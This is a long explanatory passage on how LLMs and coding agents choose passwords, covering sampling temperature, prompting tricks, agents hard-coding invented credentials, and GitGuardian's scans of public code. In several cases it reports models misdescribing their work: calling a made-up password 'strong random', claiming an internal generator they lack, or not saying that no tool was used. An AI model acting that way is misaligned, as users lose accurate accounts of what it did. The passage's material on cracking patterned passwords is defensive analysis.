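Developers can't repeat this test on newer Claude models. OpenRouter, a service that passes programmers' requests to many companies' models, lists temperature as unsupported from Claude Opus 4.7, the successor to the model Irregular tested. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave the setting out, and setting it to some values returns an error. OpenAI also restricts temperature. According to a user's table in *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, GPT-5.2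 accepts a temperature only when reasoning is switched off, which is the default.

### Why a higher limit would not be enough

Irregular is right that companies cap the temperature too low to produce strong passwords, but removing the cap would create another problem. An LLM chooses among all the tokens it knows, most of which are words or parts of words that don't belong in a password, and a high temperature makes those tokens more likely too.

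Suppose one character leads the other 69 in the password set by 10 points, and leads 100,000 unsuitable tokens by 20 points:

| Temperature | Favourite character | Other 69 characters, combined | Unsuitable tokens, combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.7% | 0.3% | 0.02% |
| 1.5 | 80% | 7% | 13% |
| 2 | 17% | 8% | 76% |

At a temperature of 1.5, the most likely token is still far ahead of the others, yet only about one 16-character password in nine would contain no unsuitable tokens. At 2, most of the output would be nonsense. The scores are invented, but the same trade-off applies to any model with a long list of unlikely tokens.

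Gu, De and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* when they asked Alibaba's open Qwen3 models for random numbers at temperatures from 0 to 2. Higher temperatures in this range brought the numbers closer to the target distribution, but the models kept favouring the same values and failed every statistical test. At temperatures from 2.5 to 10, the models still failed, often didn't put the answer in the requested format, and produced extreme numbers more often.

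These experiments probably understate what temperature alone can do. Gu and colleagues changed one setting at a time and otherwise kept the recommended ones, which limit each draw to at most the 20 most likely tokens, so no other token could be chosen at any temperature. Claude on Amazon Bedrock had a looser default limit. According to AWS's *Request and Response*, it kept the most likely tokens until their probabilities added up to 99.9% and excluded the rest.

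A programmer running an open model could solve the format problem by allowing only the 70 password characters and setting a very high temperature. Each character would then have nearly the same probability, and the passwords would be as good as the random-number generator that makes the draws. But the model's scores would no longer affect the result, so the programmer might as well use the random-number generator alone.

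### Asking the model to be less predictable

The simplest prompt tells the model that its choice must be random. Gu and colleagues tried this in a made-up security task. They told three Gemini models to pick one of four servers to inspect, each with equal probability, so that an attacker who adapted to their choices couldn't exploit them. They repeated the request 1,024 times in separate calls. An attacker who always targets the least inspected server would succeed 75% of the time against random choices with equal probability, but would have succeeded 96.6% of the time against one model and 99.9% against the other two.

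The models had the instruction and the reason for it, and some recognised that choosing evenly was the best strategy. So adding "make it truly random" to a password request probably would not help much, though nobody appears to have tested this wording on the models in Irregular's study.

Misaki and Akiba, of the Japanese company Sakana AI, found a prompt that works much better for simple choices (*String Seed of Thought*, 2025). Their prompt has the model write a long random-looking string first, then calculate its answer from that string. The models usually worked out their own method. Often they added up the numerical codes of the characters, divided the sum by the number of options and used the remainder to pick one.

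The string `k7#Q` can be used to choose between rock, paper and scissors. The ASCII codes of its four characters are 107, 55, 35 and 81, which add up to 278. Dividing 278 by 3 leaves a remainder of 2, so if rock, paper and scissors are numbered 0, 1 and 2, the choice is scissors.

Misaki and Akiba compared the answers with the requested odds. The figures below show how many answers in 100 would have to change to match those odds exactly, averaged over ten sets of 100. Even a conventional random-number program's results differ slightly from the requested odds in a sample of this size.

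| Choice | DeepSeek-R1, plain prompt | DeepSeek-R1, with string | GPT-4o, plain prompt | GPT-4o, with string | Random-number program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 25.2 | 6.3 | 16.6 | 8.2 | 4.9 |
| Coin with 30% heads | 26.2 | 4.3 | 30.0 | 10.8 | 4.0 |
| Nine options, one favoured | 45.8 | 13.7 | 63.3 | 22.2 | 12.8 |

With a plain prompt, GPT-4o answered tails all 1,000 times when the coin was supposed to land heads 30% of the time. With the string, DeepSeek-R1 came close to the random-number program in all three tasks. It also did so in tests with up to 64 options, where the method worked better than raising the temperature.

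### Why a biased string can give a fair coin flip

The characters in the string don't have to be fair themselves. Suppose each character's code is odd 70% of the time, independently of the others, and the model answers heads if the sum of the codes is odd. With one character, the two outcomes have a 70–30 split. With two characters the split is 58–42, because the sum is even whenever both codes are odd or both are even. With n characters, the more likely outcome has a probability of

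1/2 + (0.4)ⁿ / 2

This is 50.5% for five characters and 50.005% for ten. Misaki and Akiba prove similar results for more than two options. They also prove that a suitable hash function works when each character depends on the earlier ones, as long as no character is ever too predictable.

The length of the string also matters in practice. When DeepSeek-R1 chose among nine options using an 8-character string, about 45 answers in 100 would have had to change, which was no real improvement on the plain prompt. The figure fell to 14 with strings of about 24 characters, but rose to 26 with strings of about 140, probably because the model made more arithmetic mistakes.

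The strings were also biased. The open model QwQ-32B began 947 of 1,000 strings with a 7. In 50 of the 1,000 answers, it chose heads or tails using only the first character. Of those 50 strings, 45 began with a 7, and 43 of those 45 led to tails.

### Why the same method can't guarantee a strong password

A calculation can spread a string's randomness evenly over a few options, but it can't add any. The same string and method always give the same answer, so the most common answer is at least as likely as the most common string. If a model wrote one string 36% of the time, it could still produce a fair coin flip, because the other strings could bring each outcome to 50%. It couldn't choose fairly among nine options, let alone produce a strong password, because one answer would come up at least 36% of the time.

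A coin flip needs 1 bit of entropy, a choice among 64 options needs 6, and a random 16-character password needs 98. The strings that Misaki and Akiba analysed averaged about 45 characters, so each character would have to contribute about 2.2 bits to reach 98. That is possible in principle, but their tests can't confirm it, because success with 64 options shows only that a string contains roughly 6 usable bits. The GPT-5.2 password that Irregular examined averaged about 1 bit per character. At that rate, a 45-character string would have about 45 bits, less than half of what the password needs.

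The model would also have to get those bits into the password, and adding up the string's character codes loses most of them. Printable keyboard characters, apart from the space, have codes from 33 to 126, so the sum for a 45-character string has at most 4,186 possible values. A model that turned this sum into a password could write at most 4,186 different passwords, or about 12 bits.

Some models multiplied each code by a different power of a fixed number before adding the results. This avoids the limit, but a 98-bit result requires exact arithmetic on numbers about 30 digits long. Gu and colleagues found that models working without a calculator made mistakes when multiplying large numbers.

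A complicated-looking string isn't necessarily random either. Misaki and Akiba had an open model write 100 strings in a row at a temperature of 0. The strings were harder to compress when the model reasoned for longer, and Misaki and Akiba describe them as high-entropy. But the software makes no random draws at that setting. The strings therefore have close to zero entropy for an attacker who knows the setup, because running the same model with the same prompts should produce practically the same strings.

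A string prompt might improve on "Please generate a password." Testing this would require collecting thousands of passwords in separate conversations and checking for repeats and shared patterns, as Irregular and GitGuardian did on a smaller scale. Until someone does this, users have no good reason to rely on such a prompt when a password manager is available.

### Getting the randomness from outside the model

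Models do much better when the randomness comes from outside the model. Gu and colleagues put a random number between 0 and 1 in the prompt and asked Qwen3 models to convert it into a digit from 0 to 9. All the versions with at least 4 billion weights passed the statistical test. The same family had failed badly when it had to generate the random number itself.

Models can also work out the output of a random-number program without running it. Gu and colleagues gave models the program's code and a seed. For digits from 0 to 9, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the program's exact output 94.3% of the time and Qwen3-8B did so 97.5% of the time, but the smallest model tested, Qwen3-1.7B, did so only 21.3% of the time. When the models had to choose the seed themselves, they favoured certain seeds and the bias returned.

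For passwords, both methods require the user to supply enough randomness in the prompt. Someone who already has 98 random bits can turn them into a password without an LLM.

Letting the model run code is more practical. Gu and colleagues let Gemini models write and run Python in a sandbox, an isolated environment for running programs. The models wrote sensible code that called Python's `random` module, but separate runs kept producing the same results. The researchers suspect that the sandbox started each run with the same seed. An attacker who learned such a seed could reproduce every password the code generated.

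Telling the models to take a new seed from the current time mostly solved this. Gemini 3 Pro followed the instruction reliably, while Gemini 2.5 models sometimes left the seed out. Requests made at almost the same moment could still produce related results.

A time-based seed is good enough for a statistics experiment but not for a password, because an attacker can try the possible times, as Trail of Bits warned. Even if the clock counts microseconds, there are only about 86 billion possible seeds in a day, or about 36 bits. The code should use Python's `secrets` module instead, which ignores any seed the program sets. Irregular recommends two other sources of secure random numbers, the command `openssl rand` and the system file `/dev/random`.

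Irregular's "unfixable" claim is sound as practical advice about passwords that the model makes up itself. But a prompt can get a strong password from a chatbot if it makes the model run a secure generator and copy the result, because the randomness then comes from the operating system.

The generator helps only if the model runs it. In one example from Gu and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro was asked for a random digit without access to tools. According to the summary of its reasoning, it used an "internal pseudo-random number generator", which it doesn't have, and got a 3, but it then answered 8. A user who asks for a securely generated password should therefore look for the command and its output, because the model's description of what it did isn't proof.

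## When coding agents and AI browsers choose passwords themselves

A coding agent is an AI system that writes files and runs commands to complete a programming task. A chatbot without tools can only make up a password, but a coding agent can run a secure generator in one command. For example, `openssl rand -base64 12` takes 12 bytes (96 bits of entropy) from a CSPRNG and prints them as 16 characters.

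Agents also have to set passwords that the user never mentioned. Someone who asks for a web application may not realise that it includes a database, or that the database has an administrator account that needs a password. Trail of Bits saw ChatGPT and Claude make up an administrator password for a similar reason in 2024, but a chatbot's user at least has to copy the code out of the conversation. An agent can write, install and start the code while the user reads only its closing message.

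### Which method the agents chose

Irregular asked several coding agents for a password and looked at whether they ran a generator or wrote the password directly.

| Agent | Model | Asked to "generate" a password | Asked to "suggest" one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (OpenAI) | GPT-5.2-Codex | Wrote it directly in the examples described | Not reported |
| Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex | Sometimes ran a secure generator, but wrote it directly several times | Not reported |
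| Claude Code (Anthropic) | Opus 4.5 | Typically wrote it directly, sometimes ran `openssl rand` | Not reported |
| Claude Code | Opus 4.6 | Typically ran `openssl rand` or similar | Wrote it directly |
| Gemini-CLI (Google) | Gemini 3 Flash | Usually ran `openssl rand` | Wrote it directly |

Irregular also lists Cursor and Antigravity among the agents it tested, but describes no results for either.

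Longer reasoning didn't solve the problem. With its reasoning effort set to "xhigh", GPT-5.3-Codex still described a password it had made up as a "strong random password". Claude Opus 4.5 reasoned that the request was too simple to need tools, and its answer didn't mention that it had used none. In one run, GPT-5.2-Codex planned to make the password "locally, without external tools", which ruled out a secure generator. The plan also included a check with the user, but the check covered only the password's length and character types. In another run, the password in the model's reasoning differed from the one in its answer.

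A reader commenting on Schneier's blog post about the study compares this to human behaviour. People who know they should use a password manager still type a few random-looking characters when they are busy. An LLM can likewise explain secure generation when asked but fail to use it in the middle of another task.

Claude Code improved between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 when asked to "generate" a password, but it still made passwords up when asked to "suggest" one. Most users would mean the same thing by both words. Irregular doesn't explain the difference, but perhaps "generate" prompts the model to carry out an operation, while "suggest" prompts it to answer in words.

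Irregular describes how often any of this happens only with words such as "typically", "usually" and "sometimes", and gives no counts for any agent. Small tests could easily miss an occasional failure. If an agent used a secure generator in all ten tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as 26%, with 95% confidence. Even a low rate would matter in larger projects. If an agent made up 5% of its passwords, and each choice were independent, about 40% of projects that needed ten passwords would contain at least one made-up password.

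### From a request to a running database

Wording also mattered when the password was only a small part of the job. With some agents, a request to "set up a secure MariaDB server" often led to a securely generated password. MariaDB is a widely used database program. When the researchers instead asked for a MariaDB server and then told the agent to "configure a root user on the server", the agent sometimes made the password up. (Root is the account with full control of the database.)

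The requests differ in more than the word "secure". The second one splits the job into two steps and mentions the root user. Irregular doesn't say which agents it used here or how many times it tried each version, so it's unclear why the results differed.

One of the files that the agents wrote shows what such a password looks like in practice. It is for Docker Compose, a tool that starts several programs together from a written description, and it includes these lines:

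```
environment:
  MYSQL_ROOT_PASSWORD: Rt7xK9mP2vNqL4wB
  MYSQL_DATABASE: app
  MYSQL_USER: user
```

Suppose a developer asks for an application that stores customer orders. The agent adds a MariaDB database, writes a root password into the configuration and runs the command that starts everything. On its first start, MariaDB gives the root account that password. The application connects, the order page loads and the tests pass, but they would pass with any password because they only check that the programs can connect to each other.

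A developer who does open the file will see 16 jumbled letters and digits. A strength meter that assumed each character was chosen at random would rate them at about 95 bits. The developer then copies the file to a public server, along with a password that no person chose or approved. Editing the line later doesn't change the database's password, because the standard MariaDB package uses that line only when it first creates the database.

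The jumble is less random than it looks. It contains `K9mP2v`, and one of the Claude passwords in the Sky News article (`K9#mP2$vL5nQ8@xR`) starts with the same characters once its symbols are removed. GitGuardian's *The Bot Fingerprint* quotes a database password from public code, `Kx9mP2vQ8nR5tY7w`, that contains five of those characters in a row. Among uniformly random 16-character passwords made of letters and digits, only about one pair in 6 million would share a run of five. Both companies picked their examples as typical of LLMs, but that can hardly explain such a close match.

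### Fallback passwords and warnings

Irregular's other examples are easier to mistake for good practice. Programmers are supposed to keep passwords out of code and have the program read them from its environment, a set of values that the operating system passes to it. Two of the agents' files do this, but each also contains a fallback for when nobody has set a value:

- The setup script for a PostgreSQL database falls back on `P0stgr3s!S3cur3#2024`.
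- The code for a web service falls back on the access key `sk-metrics-4f8a9c2e1b7d3f6a0e5c8b9d`.

A program with a fallback password starts normally, with no sign that the developer hasn't set one. Without the fallback, it would stop or report an error, and the developer would have to supply a password.

The PostgreSQL password combines a product name, the word "secure" and a year, with digits in place of some letters, much like the passwords Kaspersky got from DeepSeek and Llama. Irregular notes that anyone who reviews the script should catch this one.

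The access key is harder to judge by eye. Its last 24 characters are hexadecimal (digits or the letters `a` to `f`), so they would have 96 bits of entropy if chosen uniformly at random. Irregular points out that digits and letters alternate throughout, a pattern that a uniformly random generator would produce about once in 36 million keys.

The key's first ten digits are also all different, so each digit from 0 to 9 appears once before any repeats. The letters run through all six possibilities, then through all six again. A generator that always followed these rules could produce about 190 trillion keys, or 47 bits of entropy. One key isn't enough to show that the model always follows them, and patterns are easy to find after the fact. But Claude and GPT-5.2 also tended to avoid repeats in their passwords.

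In another file, which held a Redis database password, the agent added a comment telling the user to change the password before real use. The warning protects only people who read the file.

### A browser that opened an account

ChatGPT Atlas was a web browser from OpenAI with an "agent mode", in which the model clicked, typed and filled in forms for the user. Irregular describes Atlas registering a new user on the discussion site Hacker News with a password the model made up. Irregular gives only this example and does not say how often this happened.

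Atlas had fewer ways to create a secure password than a coding agent. According to OpenAI's release notes, *ChatGPT Atlas* (2026), agent mode could not run code in the browser or use saved passwords or autofill data. Those limits date from the October 2025 launch, and the notes up to March 2026 list no change to them. They protect the user's existing passwords from a model that a malicious web page might trick, but they also left agent mode without a direct way to run a secure generator. It could have asked the user for a password or opened a website that generates them.

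OpenAI's *Setting up the Atlas browser* says users can save passwords and use passkeys in the browser's password manager. A passkey replaces the password with a cryptographic key on the user's device, so a model has no password to make up. But agent mode could not access the saved passwords, and many sites still require a password.

A weak password on a discussion site is less dangerous than one on a database, since the site can limit guesses and the account controls little. The same behaviour would matter more on a shop or an email service. Atlas itself is no longer a concern, as *OpenAI shuts down its Atlas browser after not even a year* (Hale, 2026) reported its withdrawal in July.

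### Leaking a secret and inventing a weak one

Code often contains secrets, meaning passwords, keys and other strings that grant access, and developers sometimes publish them by accident. Researchers have measured this related problem much more thoroughly.

Publishing a secret and inventing a weak one are different faults, and they need different fixes. If a developer pastes a key into public code, anyone who reads the code can use it, even if the key is perfectly random. Moving a password that an LLM made up to a private file stops outsiders from reading it, but an attacker might still guess it. Replacing the password with the output of `openssl rand` fixes that weakness, but doesn't help if an agent then writes the new password into public code.

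GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026*, published in March 2026, covers 1.94 billion public commits (saved sets of changes to a project) made on GitHub in 2025. About 1.5% of all commits exposed a secret, compared with 3.2% of those that name Claude Code as co-author.

Claude Code's rate peaked at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits in August, about 2.4 times the rate for human-only commits. By December it had fallen to 13, roughly the same as for humans. GitGuardian links the fall to the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September, although it also says the decline began after August.

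The yearly average of 3.2% is inconsistent with the monthly figures, which never exceeded 3.1%. Claude Code made about 7.8 million commits, 0.4% of the total, and 2.16 million of them came in December, when the rate was only 1.3%. The other eleven months would have had to average about 3.9% to bring the yearly rate up to 3.2%. The monthly figures are the better guide to recent agents because they show the change over time.

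Even the mid-year gap may have had little to do with the agent's code being more prone to leaks. From April, Claude Code's commits contained about twice as many lines as human ones, so twice as many leaks per commit would be about the same number per line. The co-author label is also optional, and GitGuardian warns in *The Bot Fingerprint* that labelled commits don't represent all the code Claude Code writes. People who use an agent may also differ from those who don't, for example in experience.

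Some coverage overgeneralized the result. SC Media's headline, *AI coding assistants twice as likely to leak secrets*, refers to assistants in general, but the 3.2% figure is for Claude Code alone.

We can learn almost nothing about invented passwords from these rates. GitGuardian could tie 55.4% of all the secrets it found in 2025 to a particular service. Such services usually issue their own keys, so an LLM can't have made up a working key. The rest include ordinary passwords, but the report doesn't separate those a model made up from those a person or a password generator chose.

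GitGuardian also argues that leaks ultimately reflect human decisions, because the developer still controls the commit. That argument is reasonable for a key the developer obtained and pasted in, but much less convincing for a database password the agent added without being asked, since the developer may not know it exists.

### Studies of how AI-written code handles passwords

A comparison from May 2026 comes closer to the question. Morkonda, Selim and Assal (2026), in *Security of LLM-generated Code*, gave 81 programming tasks to seven AI tools and searched the resulting 567 pieces of Python code for 12 kinds of flaw. They found 995 flaws. In 82 cases the code contained a hard-coded credential, meaning a password, key or username written directly into the code:

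| Tool | Hard-coded credentials |
|---|---|
| Gemini | 24 |
| IBM watsonx | 21 |
| Perplexity | 13 |
| GPT-4o | 10 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 8 |
| Phind-70B | 6 |
| Amazon CodeWhisperer | 0 |

Many of these were secret keys that a web application uses to sign its session cookies, the small files that show a user has logged in. A model that writes such a key into the code has to make it up, just as it does with a database password. An attacker who guessed the key could forge a cookie and might get in without a password. Morkonda and colleagues counted the keys but did not test how predictable they were.

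They found another 210 cases of poorly protected credentials, mostly code that stored or compared users' passwords without hashing them. These faults would put even a strong password at risk.

The numbers don't measure how often ordinary code has such flaws. The tasks came from a collection that other researchers had designed to bring out common flaws, and the models are now old. GPT-4o also did the search that found the 210 cases, and some of the code it searched was its own.

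Newer tools do better on hashing. In *The Illusion of Secure LLM Code*, Singh, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked Codex, Cursor, Antigravity and two versions of GitHub Copilot to build a small website with a login page. Even with a plain request, only Copilot with Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed to use a suitably slow hash. But the tools often did not limit login attempts, which makes a weak password more dangerous.

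Singh and colleagues also tested whether asking for security helps. Adding the word "secure" brought only small, inconsistent gains. Detailed rules from NIST helped much more, and the best results came from having the tool check its own code against the rules and then correct it. These results cast some doubt on whether "secure" alone changed the outcome in Irregular's MariaDB example, although choosing a password and building a login page are different tasks.

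Existing code can also influence an agent. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (November 2026) compares agents on identical C and C++ programming tasks, changing only whether similar code elsewhere in the project was secure. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote secure code 91% of the time when the similar code was secure and 42% when it wasn't. The average drop across five agents was about 35 percentage points. This suggests that an agent may be more likely to write a password into a file if the project's files already contain several, though the experiment didn't single out passwords.

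Testing won't reliably reveal the problem. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (Bai, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,030 runs in which agents wrote or repaired code. It confirmed 170 cases where the code passed its functional checks but still had a security flaw. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model, so the rate may not apply to current ones. Functional checks can still miss a predictable password, though, because the program works normally with one.

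### What has changed since February 2026

AI companies and password managers have since changed how agents log in to websites. In July 2026 the password manager 1Password released a connection to Claude. *1Password launches Claude browser login for AI agents* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Claude can sign in with a stored password that the model never sees. OpenAI added a similar feature to ChatGPT Work in August, according to *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* (Voorhees, 2026).

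On 2 December OpenAI extended saved logins to "dots", assistants within ChatGPT that keep working between conversations and have their own browser. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) explains that the user approves each login and the dot then stays signed in until the session expires.

These features protect existing passwords, which a password manager may well have generated securely. They don't determine what an agent does when it needs a new one. OpenAI requires the user to take over when a dot has to change a password, which should keep the model from making up the replacement. Xcelcor mentions no such rule for opening a new account, which is what Atlas was doing in Irregular's example.

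The only documented improvement in coding agents is the one Irregular saw between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Nobody appears to have repeated its tests on later models. Repeating them would be simple, since an agent's log shows whether it ran a password generator. A few hundred runs with varied wording, including tasks that never mention a password, would show how often agents run one, which Irregular's report doesn't give.

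## AI-made passwords in public code and what an attacker gains

Some of the code that developers publish on GitHub, the largest code-sharing site, contains passwords. Researchers can therefore search it for LLM-generated passwords without access to private systems.

### Searching for telltale fragments

The simplest method is to search GitHub for characters that often appear together in a model's passwords. Manthorpe reports 113 results for `K9#mP`, a common opening in Claude's passwords, and 14 for `k9#vL`, which Gemini often uses. Irregular also searched for `K7#mP9` and mentions "dozens of results" without giving a count.

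The 113 GitHub results for `K9#mP` can't be due to chance. A 16-character password drawn at random from Irregular's set of 70 characters would contain that string about once in 140 million times, so GitHub would need to hold roughly 16 billion such passwords to produce that many matches.

But few of the matches seem to protect anything. Most came from documents about good security practice, code that tests password strength, and placeholders. Irregular suspected that some belonged to real servers or services, but didn't say how many. Confirming this would have meant trying to log in, which is illegal without the owner's permission.

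The searches also don't show how common LLM-generated passwords are. If a hundred developers copy one template, a search may return a hundred results for a single password. A search for one fragment misses every other pattern, including `G7$kL9#m`, the most common opening in Irregular's Opus 4.6 list.

### GitGuardian's scan of 34 million passwords

GitGuardian wanted to recognise a model's general style instead of one fragment. It used its sample of passwords from 40 models to build Markov chains, which are tables of how often each character follows another.

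The digit 7 appears in 48 of Irregular's 50 Claude passwords. In those 48, the next character is `$` in 31 (65%), `#` in 15 (31%), and a letter in the other two. A generator that picks characters uniformly at random would choose `$` about 1.4% of the time, so `7$` is strong evidence that Claude made the password. To score a whole password, a program multiplies the probabilities of each character given the one before it.

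GitGuardian built chains for individual models, for each provider or model family, and for the whole sample, then tested them on a second batch of LLM-generated passwords. The chains identified the right model in 55% of cases and the right provider in 65%. Random guessing would be right about 2.5% of the time for the 40 models and 9% for the 11 providers. Many of the errors were between similar models, which is unsurprising when passwords from several companies share fragments.

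The researchers next ran the chains on 34 million passwords that GitGuardian had seen on GitHub between November 2025 and March 2026. They set three conditions for calling a password LLM-generated:

- A chain for a particular model predicted it with more than 75% confidence.
- A chain for a particular provider predicted it with more than 75% confidence.
- The chain for the whole sample gave it a perplexity below 100.

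GitGuardian calls this approach conservative, which suggests that a password had to meet all three conditions, though its report doesn't say so outright.

Perplexity measures how hard it is for a chain to predict a password's characters. In the usual definition, a perplexity of 100 means that the characters were, on average, as hard to predict as a fair choice among 100 options. A standard keyboard has only 94 printable characters besides the space, but a truly random string would normally score well above 94 because a chain trained on LLM-generated passwords gives very low probabilities to unfamiliar pairs of characters. A limit of 100 is therefore less lenient than the number of characters suggests.

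About 28,000 passwords met the conditions, which is 0.08% of the total, or one in 1,200. GitGuardian divided them by provider:

| Provider | Passwords | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7,951 | 28% |
| Qwen | 6,643 | 24% |
| Google | 3,184 | 11% |
| OpenAI | 2,812 | 10% |
| Amazon | 2,661 | 9% |
| Mistral | 1,710 | 6% |
| Meta (Llama) | 1,498 | 5% |
| Cohere | 1,405 | 5% |
| DeepSeek | 182 | 0.6% |
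| Microsoft | 91 | 0.3% |

These counts are a poor guide to which company's models developers use for passwords. The chains identified the wrong provider in about a third of GitGuardian's test cases, though the 75% threshold should have removed some of those errors. Repetitive passwords are also easier to detect than varied ones. This probably raises Anthropic's count and lowers OpenAI's, because Claude Opus 4.6 repeated itself far more than the GPT-5 models did.

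Most of the passwords were in JSON files, a common format for data and settings, but many were in source code and configuration files. About 1,800 of the files were `.env` files, where developers keep a program's passwords and keys. GitGuardian also found `x7QpL2n9V8F5` set as a default password for new servers in a file for Terraform, which creates servers from a written description.

GitGuardian concludes that the problem "is not widespread". ITPro wrote in February that researchers had noted AI-made passwords appearing "at an alarming rate", but Irregular had reported no rate and called its examples anecdotal.

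### How many of the 28,000 are real

GitGuardian doesn't report a false-positive rate, meaning the share of ordinary passwords that its method wrongly flags. When real cases are rare, even a tiny false-positive rate can account for most of the flags:

| False-positive rate | False alarms in 34 million | Share of the 28,000 flags |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 340 | 1% |
| 0.01% | 3,400 | 12% |
| 0.05% | 17,000 | 61% |
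| 0.1% | 34,000 | more than all of them |

The last row is impossible, so the true rate must be below about 0.08%. Even if a method correctly classified 99.95% of ordinary passwords, most of its flags would be wrong.

GitGuardian could measure the false-alarm rate by running the same chains on passwords committed before the end of 2022, when chatbots were not yet in common use, so nearly every flag would be a false alarm. Detecting a rate of 0.01% would require a few hundred thousand old passwords.

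In GitGuardian's report, about 8,700 commits contained a password attributed to Anthropic, and 41 of these (0.47%) named Claude as co-author. GitGuardian takes the 41 as confirmation that agents write passwords into code on their own. But Claude Code's co-author label appeared on about 0.4% of all public commits in 2025, so roughly 35 of 8,700 ordinary commits would have carried it. The label's share was probably above 1% in December 2025.

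The label is optional, but this is true for ordinary commits too, so the flagged commits show no clear sign of coming from Claude Code more often than others. People may have copied most of the passwords from a chatbot, or agents may have written them and developers made the commits themselves. False alarms would also explain this result. Irregular's tests are better evidence that agents choose passwords unprompted, because its researchers watched them do it.

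The scan also missed some AI-made passwords. GitGuardian left out xAI's models because a chain trained on their word-based passwords would also flag weak passwords chosen by people. The scan could also easily miss passwords from models outside its sample or from unusual prompts. The true number could be well above or below 28,000.

### What predictability adds to a leak

An attacker who finds a password in public code doesn't need to guess it. GitGuardian found 28.65 million new secrets in public commits in 2025. The Hacker News' *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026) reports that Claude Code saves commands the user has approved, including any passwords in them, and that the security company Apiiro found 2,539 credentials exposed this way in 1,994 public repositories.

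GitGuardian's scan is mainly useful as a hint of how many LLM-generated passwords exist where attackers can't read them, such as in private code or on running servers. But nobody has scanned private code in the same way, and the proportion there might be quite different.

### How an attacker would use the patterns

Kaspersky's *Cracked in under a minute* (2026) explains that cracking programs already learn from leaked passwords and try the most likely combinations first. The same approach would work for LLM-generated passwords if an attacker collected enough of them. The program would try the most common strings first, then new strings that fit the same patterns.

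Markov chains can generate strings that resemble LLM-generated passwords as well as recognise them. GitGuardian says its chains could attack these passwords far more efficiently than trying every combination, and it shows a few examples of the chains' output. It doesn't report how many real LLM-generated passwords the chains would find within a given number of guesses, a figure needed to judge the danger.

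Attackers have added a complicated-looking password to their routine guesses before. Johannes Ullrich of the SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors attacks on the internet, reports that `3245gs5662d34`, the default password of a popular video camera system, is regularly among the ten passwords attackers try most. A strength meter that assumed random lowercase letters and digits would give it about 67 bits, but that doesn't help once the password is on attackers' lists.

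### How long the guessing would take

Kaspersky used one RTX 5090, a high-end graphics card, to test passwords hashed with MD5, an old and very fast hash function. The card computed 220 billion hashes a second, 34% more than the best comparable card in 2024. An attacker doesn't have to buy one, because cloud services rent graphics cards for a few cents to a few dollars an hour.

Slow hashes greatly reduce an attacker's guessing speed. The documentation for Dropbox's *zxcvbn*, one of the strength meters Irregular used, assumes 10,000 guesses a second against a well-designed slow hash. TechSpot, citing figures from the security company Hive Systems, reports that twelve RTX 5090 graphics cards would need 15 minutes to try every eight-digit number against bcrypt, a widely used slow hash. That is about 9,300 guesses a second per card, close to the *zxcvbn* assumption. Hive Systems' *Are Your Passwords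 in the Green?* (2026) sets bcrypt to 1,024 rounds of hashing, and each doubling of the rounds would halve the attacker's speed.

For guesses on a live login page, Dropbox assumes 100 an hour if the site limits attempts and 10 a second if it doesn't. The table shows how long an attacker would need to make 2²⁰ guesses, 2²⁷ guesses, or every guess for a random 16-character password:

| Setting | 20 bits | 27 bits | 98 bits |
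|---|---|---|---|
| Login page, 100 an hour | 1.2 years | 153 years | 4 × 10²³ years |
| Login page, 10 a second | 29 hours | 155 days | 10²¹ years |
| Stolen slow hash, 10,000 a second | 1.7 minutes | 3.7 hours | 10¹⁸ years |
| Stolen fast hash, 220 billion a second | 5 microseconds | 0.6 milliseconds | 48 billion years |

Irregular says the 98-bit password would take billions of years to crack "even with a strong supercomputer". That estimate is too high for a fast hash, which 10,000 of these cards would crack in about 5 million years. The difference doesn't matter in practice, because both times are far too long for an attacker.

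The 20-bit and 27-bit columns are less certain, because entropy doesn't reliably predict the number of guesses needed when some passwords are likelier than others, as they are here. Both columns also hold only if the attacker has a list that contains the right password and is sorted from most to least likely.

These doubts hardly matter for a fast hash. Even at the higher estimate of 43 bits for GPT-5.2, one card could try all 2⁴³ possibilities in 40 seconds. With a slow hash, that would take about 28 years, while a 20-bit password would take 1.7 minutes. Slow hashing may therefore protect some LLM-generated passwords quite well, depending on which estimate is closer to the truth.

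### What limits and slow hashes can't protect

Slow hashes and login limits do little to protect a password near the top of an attacker's list. An attacker could try all 30 different passwords from Irregular's Claude list without reaching NIST's cap of 100 failed attempts. By the Good–Turing estimate, those 30 would open about 48% of accounts whose owners got their passwords by sending Claude the same prompt under the same conditions.

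The same estimate for GPT-5.2 is much lower, at roughly 4% of such accounts, even if an attacker tries all 49 different strings, because only one of its 50 passwords appeared twice. For Gemini 3 Flash, which never repeated a password, the estimate is close to zero. An attacker would need a long list of new strings to guess either model's passwords, so a limit of 100 attempts would usually stop the attack.

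Some logins don't limit password attempts, however. The AI tools that Singh and colleagues tested often built websites without a limit, and an agent that sets up a database may not add one either.

A thief with a database of stolen hashes doesn't need to know which users got their passwords from an LLM. If the database has a million accounts, each with its own salt, testing Claude's 30 passwords on all of them takes 30 million hashes, or 50 minutes at 10,000 hashes a second. Without salts, as Kaspersky explains, an attacker can compare each computed hash with the whole database, so 30 hashes would be enough. Adding the most common passwords from many models to an ordinary cracking list would therefore add very little to an attacker's work.

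Not knowing which model made a password matters more on a login page, where an attacker has few guesses. An attacker who doesn't know the model, or roughly what the victim asked it, has to divide those guesses among many likely passwords.

Ordinary passwords are still much better targets for someone who tries one guess on many accounts. GitGuardian attributed 0.023% of its 34 million passwords to Anthropic. Even if 36% of those were the same string, that string would open only about one account in 12,000. The most common password in Bonneau's Yahoo data would have opened one in 93. The two groups of passwords aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is more than a hundredfold, so even a large error wouldn't change the conclusion.

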